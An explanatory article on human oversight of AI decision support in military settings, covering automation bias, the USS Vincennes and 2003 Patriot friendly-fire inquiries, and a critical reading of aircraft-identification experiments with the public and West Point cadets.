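# Human-AI decision-making and human oversight in defence and national security

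## How people and AI systems share a military decision

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out objects in sensor data, recommend targets, draft plans and sort incoming intelligence. In most of these uses, the software is a decision-support system, which gives a person information, predictions or recommendations and leaves the decision to them. The person provides human oversight, which means they can understand, question, change or stop what an AI system recommends or does, and have the time and authority to do so.

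An accurate system and a competent officer can still make poor decisions together if the officer follows the system when it is wrong or overrules it when it is right. Researchers therefore study joint performance, which is the quality of the final decisions the two reach. Joint performance depends only partly on the accuracy of the AI.

### One radar contact, from sensor to action

Suppose a warship's radar detects an aircraft flying towards the ship, and the crew must decide whether it is hostile. The radar provides only echoes, so software joins successive echoes into a track that gives one object's position, course, speed and height, and discards echoes that look like waves or birds. The crew then try to identify the aircraft by checking whether it answers the automatic radio query used to identify aircraft, whether it is on a civil air route, and whether it is climbing or descending.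 An AI classifier can do part of this work and attach a label such as "probably military", with a confidence score.

The next step is a recommendation that ranks the threat and proposes warning the pilot by radio, continuing to watch, or preparing a particular weapon. An officer with the necessary authority approves, changes or rejects it. The crew then act and afterwards assess what happened.

The Royal Navy's *Navy tests artificial intelligence against supersonic missiles* (2021) describes a trial of two AI systems aboard the destroyer HMS Dragon and the frigate HMS Lancaster during a NATO exercise with live missiles. Startle gave alerts and recommendations to the sailors who monitor the air picture. Sycoiea built on it by identifying incoming missiles and advising on the best weapon against them. The navy claimed that Sycoiea did this faster than the most experienced operator, and a sailor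 aboard Lancaster said he had spotted threats sooner than usual. The navy gave no figures for false alerts or for how often sailors acted on them, so the trial supports a claim about the speed of decisions but not their quality. The UK government's *Largest ever UK defence AI trial conducted across land, sea and air* describes a later trial, using land, sea and air equipment, that collected data for developing military AI, including AI that detects threats at sea.

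By the time the officer approves anything, software may have shaped every earlier stage, and its mistakes carry forward. If it has merged two aircraft into one track, the classifier labels an object that does not exist, and the weapon recommendation follows correctly from a false premise. An officer who sees only the label and the proposed weapon is unlikely to notice the error. To catch it, the officer needs access to the underlying evidence, such as the track's history or data from a second sensor.

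Military decisions on land often take days. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) condense several national doctrines into four phases of targeting. Commanders set objectives, staffs identify targets and choose the means of attack, forces carry out the mission, and analysts assess its effect. Forces strike the target in the third phase, but the decision to strike may have been made in either of the first two. Decision-support systems can be used in all four phases. They may describe a situation, for instance by flagging a vehicle in a drone video, or predict events, such as where an enemy unit will move. They may also recommend what to do, for instance by drafting a course of action, which is a possible plan for who does what, when and with which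 resources.

### Where decision support ends and an autonomous weapon begins

The classifier that labels the radar contact could also be part of an autonomous weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* explains that the user does not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike, and may not even know them. Such a weapon does not have to use AI, and Blanchard and Bruun point out that landmines sometimes count as autonomous weapons.

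Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems differ in how directly a mistake can cause harm. A false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead straight to an attack. Blanchard and Bruun argue that one by a decision-support system leads to harm only indirectly, because a person must first act on it.

With a human in the loop, a system acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts on its own while a person watches and can intervene, so it will still fire if the person freezes or looks away. Navies nonetheless have a reason to want a human on the loop, because waiting for approval takes time and a missile at twice the speed of sound covers about 20 kilometres in half a minute.

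An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds is formally in the loop, but the outcome differs little from that of an autonomous weapon with a short delay. Blanchard and Bruun call this person a passive approver. One cause they name is automation bias, which means relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants, for example by following its wrong advice. People also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, in which they reject an algorithm's advice even though it is more reliable than their own judgement. Designers hope for calibrated reliance, in which the officer follows the system when it is likely to be right and overrides it when it is likely to be wrong.

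### Working as a team

Much military writing treats the officer and the software as a team. Human-machine teaming means setting up people and AI systems to work on one task together, with divided roles and two-way communication. *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024), a guide from a British and an American think tank, identifies a team by a feedback loop that changes the behaviour of both sides. Its example is a drone in contested airspace. The operator's control limits what the drone does, and the targets the drone classifies by itself change what the operator does next. Artillery has no such loop, because gunners can predict what a gun will do and it produces no information of its own that they must take into account.

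Kaushal and colleagues expect good human-AI teams to outperform both people and machines working alone, because people are better at tasks that depend on context and machines are better at volume, speed and repetition. Outperforming both is called complementarity. *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a review by the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, judges that a team will achieve this only if the people in it can predict the AI system's behaviour, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions from its output and control it in time. This is expert judgement and does not include a measured success rate.

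The word "team" also has critics. One is the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who fears that it misleads users about what software can do and prefers "supertools". The committee discussed his objection but kept the metaphor, while conceding that the AI systems of the time fell well short of an effective teammate. It also said that being on a team does not imply equal authority, and reported general agreement in the field that the human should be in charge.

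### Why there must be a person at all

One reason is that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, places its duties on people. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, the ICRC argues that those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must determine whether it is lawful, and remain accountable for that determination. It accepts that suitable software may help to reduce civilian harm. But the officer who orders fire on the radar contact must still personally judge that it is a lawful target, whatever label the screen shows.

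The practical reason to involve people in a military decision is that they can correct a machine's errors. Jane Walker and Lucy Smeddle, in a UK government concept note of May 2024, describe how an adversary can alter the inputs to a classifier so that it mistakes a weapon for a harmless object. An enemy can also hide things. Walker and Smeddle argue that people can sometimes guess what is missing, which is harder for machines to do. But they also recognise that human judgement is flawed. They count more than 100 known cognitive biases and add deference to rank, which may make a lieutenant hesitate to reject a recommendation that the captain has already seen and liked.

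Military decisions are also subject to political accountability. In a democracy, the armed forces answer to a government, which answers to a legislature and to voters. After a mistaken strike, somebody has to explain the decision and bear the consequences, perhaps by losing a command or a ministry. Software cannot bear those consequences because it has nothing to lose. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) wants the US military to organise AI agents as subordinates, but grants that they do not become answerable as a person in a post does, and concludes that commanders must own every authority and risk.

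Although people tend to cite these reasons together, one officer at one console may not satisfy all of them. An officer with eight seconds and a single screen is legally responsible for the order, and an inquiry can question her, but she could not have corrected anything. An engineer who adjusts the classifier after a run of false alarms may prevent more errors than any officer on watch, and a minister may answer in parliament for a contact he heard about the next morning. Walker and Smeddle ask how far back along the development chain the blame should go when a fully autonomous system fails, but leave the question open.

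Meaningful human control is the demand that people understand and influence the use of force enough to be responsible for it. Governments and scholars disagree about exactly what it requires. One version, which the National Academies take from the NATO researchers Boardman and Butcher, requires freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system's behaviour, time to do so, sufficient understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do. The officer with eight seconds formally has freedom of choice but clearly lacks the time.

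### When review makes the result worse

Error correction, unlike the other reasons, lends itself to arithmetic. Take a yes-or-no decision, hostile or not hostile, and let the AI err with probability *e*. A reviewer looks at every output and either accepts or reverses it. Reversing a wrong answer makes it right, and reversing a right answer makes it wrong. Let *c* be the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Then:

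final error = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term is the errors that slip past the reviewer, and the second is the errors that the reviewer adds.

In an invented example, *e* = 5%, *c* = 60% and *f* = 4%. Out of 1,000 contacts, the AI gets 50 wrong. The reviewer catches 30 of these and misses 20, but also wrongly changes 38 of the 950 that the AI got right. The total is 58 wrong decisions, or 5.8%, compared with 5% without review. The reviewer catches most of the AI's mistakes and rarely interferes with a correct output, but still makes the result worse because correct outputs are so much more common than wrong ones.

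Review reduces the number of errors only if *ec* is larger than (1 − *e*)*f*. At an AI error rate of 5%, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to reverse a wrong output as a right one. With *c* at 60%, *f* has to stay below about 3.2%. The better the AI, the harder this becomes, as the same invented reviewer shows when paired with three different systems:

| AI error rate | Errors the reviewer misses | Errors the reviewer adds | Final error |
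|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.0% | 3.2% | 11.2% |
| 5% | 2.0% | 3.8% | 5.8% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 4.0% | 4.4% |

The reviewer nearly halves the errors of the poor system and more than quadruples those of the good one.

The same formula describes failures of reliance. Automation bias lowers *c*. In the extreme case, a reviewer who approves everything has *c* and *f* both at zero, which leaves the AI's error rate unchanged. Algorithm aversion raises *f*. A reviewer who ignores the AI, and errs equally often whether the AI is right or wrong, reproduces the human error rate. Complementarity requires a final error rate below both the AI's and the human's, so the reviewer has to override the AI selectively. If the reviewer in the example could reduce *f* to 2%, the final error rate would fall to 3.9%.

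The model weights all mistakes equally, although shooting down an airliner and letting a missile through have different consequences, and a commander might accept more errors overall to have fewer of one kind. It also treats *c* and *f* as fixed, but they probably vary with time pressure, workload and how often the system has been right that day. Testing the accuracy of the AI alone cannot measure either number. That requires experiments that show people both right and wrong AI outputs on cases where the experimenters know the truth.

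### How many people now use these tools

According to the ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), AI decision support is now fully integrated into armed conflicts, mainly in planning, targeting and the assessment of attacks. The clearest user figures are from the United States, for Maven Smart System, a platform that fuses intelligence and speeds up targeting. A senior Pentagon official said in September that its users had grown from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps told its units at all echelons to give authorised personnel Maven accounts (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

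GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for general-purpose AI models, is far larger. The department's AI chief put its users at up to 2 million a week, compared with perhaps 80,000 people who used any AI in the department before it, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. Few of them are likely to be choosing targets. The platform's version of ChatGPT is for unclassified work, and the tasks listed in ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Partners With OpenAI to Add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* are mostly paperwork, such as summaries of policy, procurement documents and internal reports. All these figures count users, and none gives the number of decisions the tools informed or how often users rejected the software's proposals.

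## Two air-defence failures: USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

Official accident inquiries are better evidence than user numbers of how well a crew and its system decide under pressure, because investigators can compare the system's recordings with what the crew believed at the time. The US Navy held such an inquiry in 1988, after the USS Vincennes, a cruiser equipped with the Aegis air-defence system, shot down an airliner. American and British investigators did the same after the US Army's Patriot system destroyed two friendly jets in 2003. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists both Aegis and Patriot among the systems that can select and engage targets by themselves under defined conditions, but people decided to fire in all three shootings.

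### The Vincennes and Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. Four minutes after the cruiser opened fire on them, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civil and military aircraft shared. Seven minutes later, the Vincennes destroyed the Airbus with two missiles, killing the roughly 290 people on board.

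The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) consists of the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, and comments from the officers who reviewed them. Engineers could reconstruct the flight almost second by second from the tapes of Aegis, the system that combined the ship's radar, command computers, displays and weapons controls. However, they could not recover what the captain and two of his senior officers had called up on their own consoles.

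The radar detected the aircraft 47 nautical miles away, and an operator labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy". The crew then queried its transponder, the device that answers identification requests with a code. Only military aircraft send Mode II replies, while Mode III is the civil mode that military aircraft can also use. Flight 655 sent a Mode III reply, code 6760, throughout its flight. But on his separate query console, the identification supervisor saw a Mode II reply with a code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. He announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice network, and a colleague tagged the track "F-14" on the large screens in the command room.

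According to Fogarty, the supervisor's equipment accepted replies only from a set distance, which stayed fixed unless the supervisor changed it by hand. He had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, so his console was still collecting replies from the airfield after the airliner had flown on. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, so a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the Mode II reply. Two other operators later recalled seeing the same code, but the Aegis recordings contain only Mode III for that track.

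The ship radioed repeated warnings on the military and civil distress frequencies, and nobody answered. Fogarty thought the pilots were probably too busy with the climb to monitor the civil frequency. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were for, and some on the military frequency addressed an "Iranian fighter".

Captain Will Rogers, who commanded the Vincennes, told the regional commander that he would fire on an approaching F-14 at 20 miles unless it turned away. The regional commander could have refused, but he agreed on condition that the ship warned the aircraft first. He had no live data link to check the identification. Around the same time, an officer in the command room noticed the aircraft slowly climbing, jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand in acknowledgement. He held fire when the aircraft reached 20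 miles, partly because the ship had detected no radar emissions from a fighter.

At about 15 miles, the coordinator who passed aircraft data over the voice network began to report that the aircraft was descending, when in fact it was still climbing. Several colleagues also remembered a descent. Their recollections differ widely from the recordings:

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude in the Aegis recordings | Altitude an operator later recalled |
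|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 22 | 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet |
| 15 | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 10 | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |

Some of these memories may have formed after the shooting. Fogarty traced one recollection of 7,800 feet to a reading from 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the airliner was already falling. But the coordinator's reports of a descent did reach Rogers before he fired. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit that belief. Fogarty also allowed that the coordinator may simply have read out the distance, which really was falling, and that listeners may have taken it for altitude.

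Rogers relied on an experienced air-defence officer beside him to check such reports. The large screens could not display altitude in real time. The officer had a small readout that would have shown the aircraft climbing, but he did not look at it. He was also relaying radio reports on both the air and surface battles, and he said afterwards that he had no reason to doubt the people reporting to him. Rogers was watching the gunboats, one of his guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots had thrown books and loose equipment to the floor. He decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first became aware of the aircraft, and only 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

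After the engagement, the ship's report still described the aircraft as descending at 7,800 feet, and the Pentagon at first told the public that it had been diving outside its air corridor. Fogarty found that it had been climbing inside the corridor, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

### Whether Aegis identified the airliner

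*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives a different account, in which Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this output. The paper uses the case to show that algorithm aversion can be as harmful as automation bias, and cites *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

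The Navy's investigation contradicts this. Aegis recorded a steady climb and a Mode III code, both of which fit an airliner, but did not use them to identify the type of aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior US military officer, said in his review that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types, and that people still had to make that judgement. Operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one by radar. A crew member had labelled the track "F-14", the only aircraft type attached to it.

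The transponder code also did not prove that the aircraft was civilian, because US forces had seen Iranian military aircraft use every transponder mode and sometimes follow civil routes. The crew had to combine the code with the climb, the air corridor and the airline timetable to recognise Flight 655, but the flight had left 27 minutes late. An operator aboard the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, still concluded from the Mode III reply and the altitude that it was a passenger flight. A shipmate recalled that the two of them had told their superior, who did not remember hearing it.

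The crew of the Vincennes therefore misread or overlooked correct data. They did not reject a correct recommendation, because the system gave none, so training them to defer to its recommendations would not have helped. Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and find a way to make the query equipment follow the selected aircraft.

The officers who reviewed Fogarty's findings disagreed about whether correct information would have saved the airliner. General George Crist, who headed US forces in the Middle East, thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and that a climbing aircraft could still have attacked. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on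 the Aegis data alone. Crowe is right that the "assumed hostile" label made the crew treat an unknown aircraft as a threat until somebody proved otherwise. But Fogarty also called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent, so a correct report would have given Rogers a reason to wait.

### Patriot in Iraq

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were deployed to shoot down ballistic missiles. They had no general air-defence role, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. In the early hours of 23 March, local time, one battery destroyed a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force (RAF) inquiry into the loss.

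Patriot's computer classified tracks by their flight profile and other characteristics, including whether they answered an identification query. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because the engineers had based them on the many types that exist worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria when it began its descent, and the crew's radar display showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew queried the track, got no answer, and had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence, so they were the last people who could have stopped the engagement. If they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

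The lack of a transponder reply seemed to confirm the symbol, but the inquiry concluded that the Tornado's encrypted transponder mode had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted mode, for which the battery had not loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and saw little of the wider air picture. They were fully trained, but their training had focused on generic threats and taught them little about recognising false alarms.

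On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White as he flew his F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Two batteries each reported an incoming Iraqi missile, and this time a command centre ordered one of them to prepare to launch, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The military's investigators blamed operators at the two batteries, Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*. The published summary of the investigation does not explain why both batteries were wrong, so it is hard to judge how much of that blame belongs to the operators.

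The Defense Science Board's *Patriot System Performance* (2005), a public summary of a classified report by a Pentagon advisory panel, examined both shootings and a third incident, in which an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. The panel considered Patriot a substantial success against missiles. The system had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas and almost certainly destroyed every one. But encrypted identification had worked very badly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and batteries could be almost cut off from other air-defence units. The system operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

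That approach suits a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, though, Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. It also engaged two friendly aircraft by mistake. Those two made up nearly one in five of the eleven engagements the panel describes, although they amounted to only about one mistake per 20,000 sorties. When real threats are this rare, even very accurate software produces a worrying share of false alarms, and the crew has to be able to recognise them. The panel recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which it said would require changes to software, displays and training.

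### What went wrong between crew and system

The Vincennes crew had correct data available but acted on a false picture that they had largely created themselves. In the Tornado case, the computer created the false picture and the Patriot crew accepted it. A general instruction to trust the system more, or to trust it less, would therefore have been wrong for one of the two crews.

The Patriot case is closer to automation bias, but the word "bias" may put too much of the responsibility on the operators. They checked the symbol in the one way readily available to them, and the check failed. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares Patriot with Aegis and concludes that organisations can use the same technology differently, and that their choices of doctrine, training and certification can build automation bias into its use. The British findings support this, since the US Army had taught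 Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. CSET also concludes that organisations can reduce the bias, although accidents remain possible.

The official inquiries give the interface a larger role than CSET's summary of the comparison does, which lists training, processes and policies as the factors. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's displays, among other things, were poorly suited to the war in Iraq. After seeing a partial reconstruction of the Vincennes engagement, Crowe wanted Aegis to show crucial information separately, so that a captain would not have to look back and forth between displays. Training could have encouraged the air-defence officer to check his readout, but a better display would have shown him the altitude without a separate check.

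Agreement between people or machines also gave less protection than it seemed to, because a second opinion is useful only if its source is unlikely to share the first one's mistake. Three other crew members on the Vincennes backed the coordinator's belief that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe doubted that they had all reached it independently. The command centre in Iraq had reports from two Patriot batteries, but the second report added little if both had misclassified the jet for the same reason.

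The Navy made a similar error in December 2024. Over the Red Sea, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 that had been mistaken for an anti-ship missile, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the accident to many problems, some of them systemic.

### Lessons for systems that learn from data

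Patriot applied criteria that people had programmed into it, whereas many newer classifiers learn their own from examples. A crew member with a minute to decide, one symbol on a screen and no independent information is in much the same position with either kind of system. Both kinds also have to distinguish rare threats from thousands of friendly flights.

A neural network is usually harder to investigate and correct than Patriot's software was. The RAF inquiry could examine Patriot's criteria, see that they were too broad for Iraq and recommend narrower ones. A neural network usually contains no such readable list, so investigators must infer what it responds to from tests, and they may not test the conditions in which it fails. Retraining can also change its errors after a crew has learned to expect the old ones. Kahn and colleagues add that AI errors now often look plausible, which makes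 them harder to spot, although the false missile on the Patriot screen looked plausible too.

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that brittleness and opacity are design problems, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely set once a system is in service. Patriot's broad criteria fit that argument, but the missing codes, the delayed communications equipment and a flight route planned without regard to the batteries do not. The coalition could have corrected all three without redesigning the system.

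Accident inquiries also cannot establish how often crews make these mistakes, because nobody holds an inquiry when an operator correctly ignores a false alarm. Experiments such as the aircraft-identification tests that Kahn and colleagues ran with West Point cadets can measure that rate.

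## The aircraft-identification experiments with the public and West Point cadets

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, and Lauren Kahn, a researcher on military AI, designed an experiment in which people identify an aircraft, receive advice and decide whether to change their answer. They tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries and reported the results in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; final version 2024). In May 2025, they and Laura Resnick Samotin ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy.

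### The task and the advice

Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They could tell from the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit, and learned after each one whether they had been right. They then had 10 or 7 seconds to answer in each of ten rounds, with parts of the aircraft hidden. In the five harder rounds, one of the three features was entirely hidden, so participants could not verify the answer from the picture.

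After the participant's first answer, a supposed teammate recommended "friendly" or "enemy". The instructions described this teammate as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained for these conditions or still in testing. The participant could then keep or change the first answer. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

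The "AI" existed only as a description given to participants. The researchers decided at random whether each recommendation would be right, so every kind of adviser was right about half the time. With two possible answers, the advice was no better than a coin toss, and a participant who could recognise the aircraft did best to ignore it. Participants could not have learned this from the descriptions, and a reasonable person would have expected an extensively tested system to do better.

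### A little knowledge of AI

In the nine-country study, participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. They did so most often when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst, but when the adviser was still in testing, they were more willing to follow an AI than a human. People who had identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answer after AI advice about 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for people who had got them all wrong.

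Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how much people already knew about AI. They gave each participant a background score between 0 and 1, based on their answers to two quiz questions, how much they had heard about AI, and whether they had programmed or used AI applications. They expected novices to distrust AI, beginners to overestimate their understanding of it, and experienced people to know its limits. The prediction about beginners comes from the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject become overconfident.

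The results followed this pattern. In the statistical model, the chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% at the lowest background score, rose to 25%, and fell to 16% at the highest. The top end of the curve is the least certain, because only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions fully correctly and none scored above about 0.9. The published coefficients give 16% only at a score of 1, and roughly 19% at 0.9. The raw averages also fall among the best-informed quarter of participants, so the decline is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

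The curve also counts every change of answer, including changes that corrected a mistake, so it measures reliance on the AI, and a high point does not necessarily mean a high error rate. One result in the appendix comes closer to measuring judgement. Among participants who had done poorly during practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rather than introduced one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. At least in this group, people who knew more about AI seem to have been better at choosing which advice to take.

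### How the cadets responded

The course director of a compulsory course in international relations invited 529 cadets to take the survey, offering a tiny number of bonus points, and 236 completed it. Kahn and colleagues compared these 236 with 702 people from the earlier public survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Cadets changed their answers about half as often as the public, in 6.5% of rounds compared with 11.6%. (The paper's summary tables give 14% and 23%, an unexplained discrepancy, but cadets still changed their answers less often.) Cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser was well tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it was still in testing (4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference (6.5% and 6.1%). The young members of the public barely distinguished between advisers by either testing or type.

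Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of justified confidence, meaning that the cadets based their trust on evidence about performance. This was sensible given what the cadets knew. But the well-tested adviser was wrong as often as the other one, so trusting it more did not make them more accurate. Tests show only how a system performs in similar conditions, so a crew with the same habit could overtrust a well-tested system in unfamiliar ones. The cadets also responded similarly to AI and human advisers, which suggests that the experiment measured how they take advice in general, with little specific to machines.

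### Two ways to count the errors

To study mistakes, Kahn and colleagues used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer against the picture. They counted changing an answer to match wrong advice as automation bias, and not following correct advice as algorithm aversion. The table gives their results, with a final row calculated as if exactly half the advice was right.

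| Easier rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed to match wrong advice, share of all trials | 9.0% (143) | 3.9% (20) |
| Changed to match wrong advice, share of wrong-advice trials, adjusted | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| "Algorithm aversion", share of all trials | 45.1% (718) | 44.4% (229) |
| "Algorithm aversion", share of correct-advice trials, estimated | about 90% | about 89% |

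The lower pair of automation-bias figures, 9.0% and 3.9%, includes trials in which the AI was right and this mistake was impossible. The higher pair, 18.2% and 8.3%, covers only trials with wrong advice and is adjusted for practice score, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. The rates roughly double because about half the advice was wrong.

The higher pair of figures is more useful to a commander who wants to know what happens when the system fails. Even those figures understate the risk that the AI will lead a person who starts out right to change their answer, because some participants had already chosen the same wrong answer as the AI and had nothing to change. Nor did the cadets catch all of the other 91.7% of the AI's errors, since in some of those trials they had already agreed with it.

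The aversion figures have a more serious problem. Their total appears to include every trial with AI advice, whether or not the advice contradicted the participant. The 702 members of the public each completed five easier rounds, and four in nine rounds should have had AI advice, which gives 1,560 trials, close to the 1,592 in the table. The advice was correct in about 796 of those 1,592 trials. If all 718 cases of "aversion" were real rejections, the public would have rejected 90% of the correct advice. The same calculation gives 89% for the cadets.

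Those rates are implausible, especially for cadets who had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly. Most of them would have answered correctly, received advice that agreed, and had no reason to change. The measure almost certainly counts people as averse to algorithms when they answered "enemy", got the same answer from the AI and kept theirs. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in the first answer, but a person who agrees with the AI has not rejected its advice for either reason.

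The true rate depends on how often first answers were wrong. If first answers were as accurate as during practice, the public rejected about 80% of the correct advice that contradicted them, and the cadets about half. If both groups were right 65% of the time, both rejected around 70%. These are rough estimates, but they show that the nearly identical 45.1% and 44.4% are consistent with either a large difference between the groups or almost none. The two figures also cannot support the paper's claim that both groups were more prone to aversion than to automation bias.

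Cadets followed wrong advice less often, and this finding does not depend on the aversion measure. But it is a weaker claim than saying they were better calibrated. Cadets changed their answers about half as often overall, and changed them to match wrong advice slightly less than half as often. A participant who never changed an answer would have shown no automation bias, but would also have gained nothing from a good system.

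### Why the cadets may have done better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in decision-making and AI explains the difference, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. Defense One (2026) went further, reporting that the academy's efforts "seemed to work" and that cadets were less likely to trust a mistaken chatbot. The experiment did not include a chatbot or a comparison group of similar cadets without the training.

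The cadets were also much better at identifying aircraft. The young members of the public averaged 52% in the practice rounds, where guessing would give 50%. Someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart loses little by taking advice, so some of what the researchers counted as automation bias may have been a lack of skill or effort. A gap remains in the adjusted comparison, which accounts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

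There are reasons to doubt that knowledge of AI is the explanation. Cadets had an average background score of 0.41, compared with 0.25 for the public, and Kahn and colleagues place them further along the earlier study's curve, towards good calibration. But while 0.41 is past the peak in the raw averages, near 0.2, it is not clearly past the peak of the fitted curve, near 0.42. The two papers also calculate the score differently. In the cadet paper's analysis, neither AI background nor trust in AI had a detectable effect on following wrong advice.

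Cadets who disagreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans outnumbered those who agreed by 6.9 percentage points. Among the public, agreement exceeded disagreement by 26.6 points. The cadets were still enthusiastic about AI's potential benefits, so a general dislike of the technology does not explain their reluctance to follow it.

The groups also took the survey three years apart, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time generative AI had become far more familiar. Kahn and colleagues argue that the aircraft task had not changed and that most people still knew little about AI. But they accept that greater exposure to AI tools explains some of the cadets' higher background scores. Civilian students in 2025 might have responded more like the cadets. A new survey of American students would have tested this and avoided comparing one country with nine.

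The number of mistakes was also small, with the cadets following wrong AI advice 20 times in total. The 95% confidence interval for their adjusted rate runs from 4.4% to 12.1%, and the public's from 15.0% to 21.3%. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain, and the experiment does not establish its cause.

### What a survey leaves out

West Point supplies many of the Army's future leaders, and junior personnel often do identification work, so cadets are a reasonable group to study. But they had not yet commanded a unit or spent years using a system that was usually right. With experience, an officer might learn where a system fails, or might come to see checking it as pointless. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with non-commissioned officers, other services and officers later in their careers.

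The time limits created some pressure, but participants had only one picture to look at, no superior was waiting for an answer, and a wrong answer had no consequences. The crew of the USS Vincennes, by contrast, had to identify an aircraft during a gun battle. Real danger could make people check more carefully or leave them less able to check, so the survey's error rates could be higher or lower than those in combat.

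The advice was also wrong far more often than anyone would accept from a system in real use. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A crew used to a reliable system may therefore be less prepared for its next mistake than a cadet taking advice from an unfamiliar source.

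Participants always gave their own answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, so they had to look at the aircraft first and had a judgement to defend. On many military displays, the label appears first. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 began with a missile symbol on the screen and had to find a reason to doubt it. An AI label may influence people more when they have not already committed to an answer, so the cadets' 8.3% figure may not apply to such displays.

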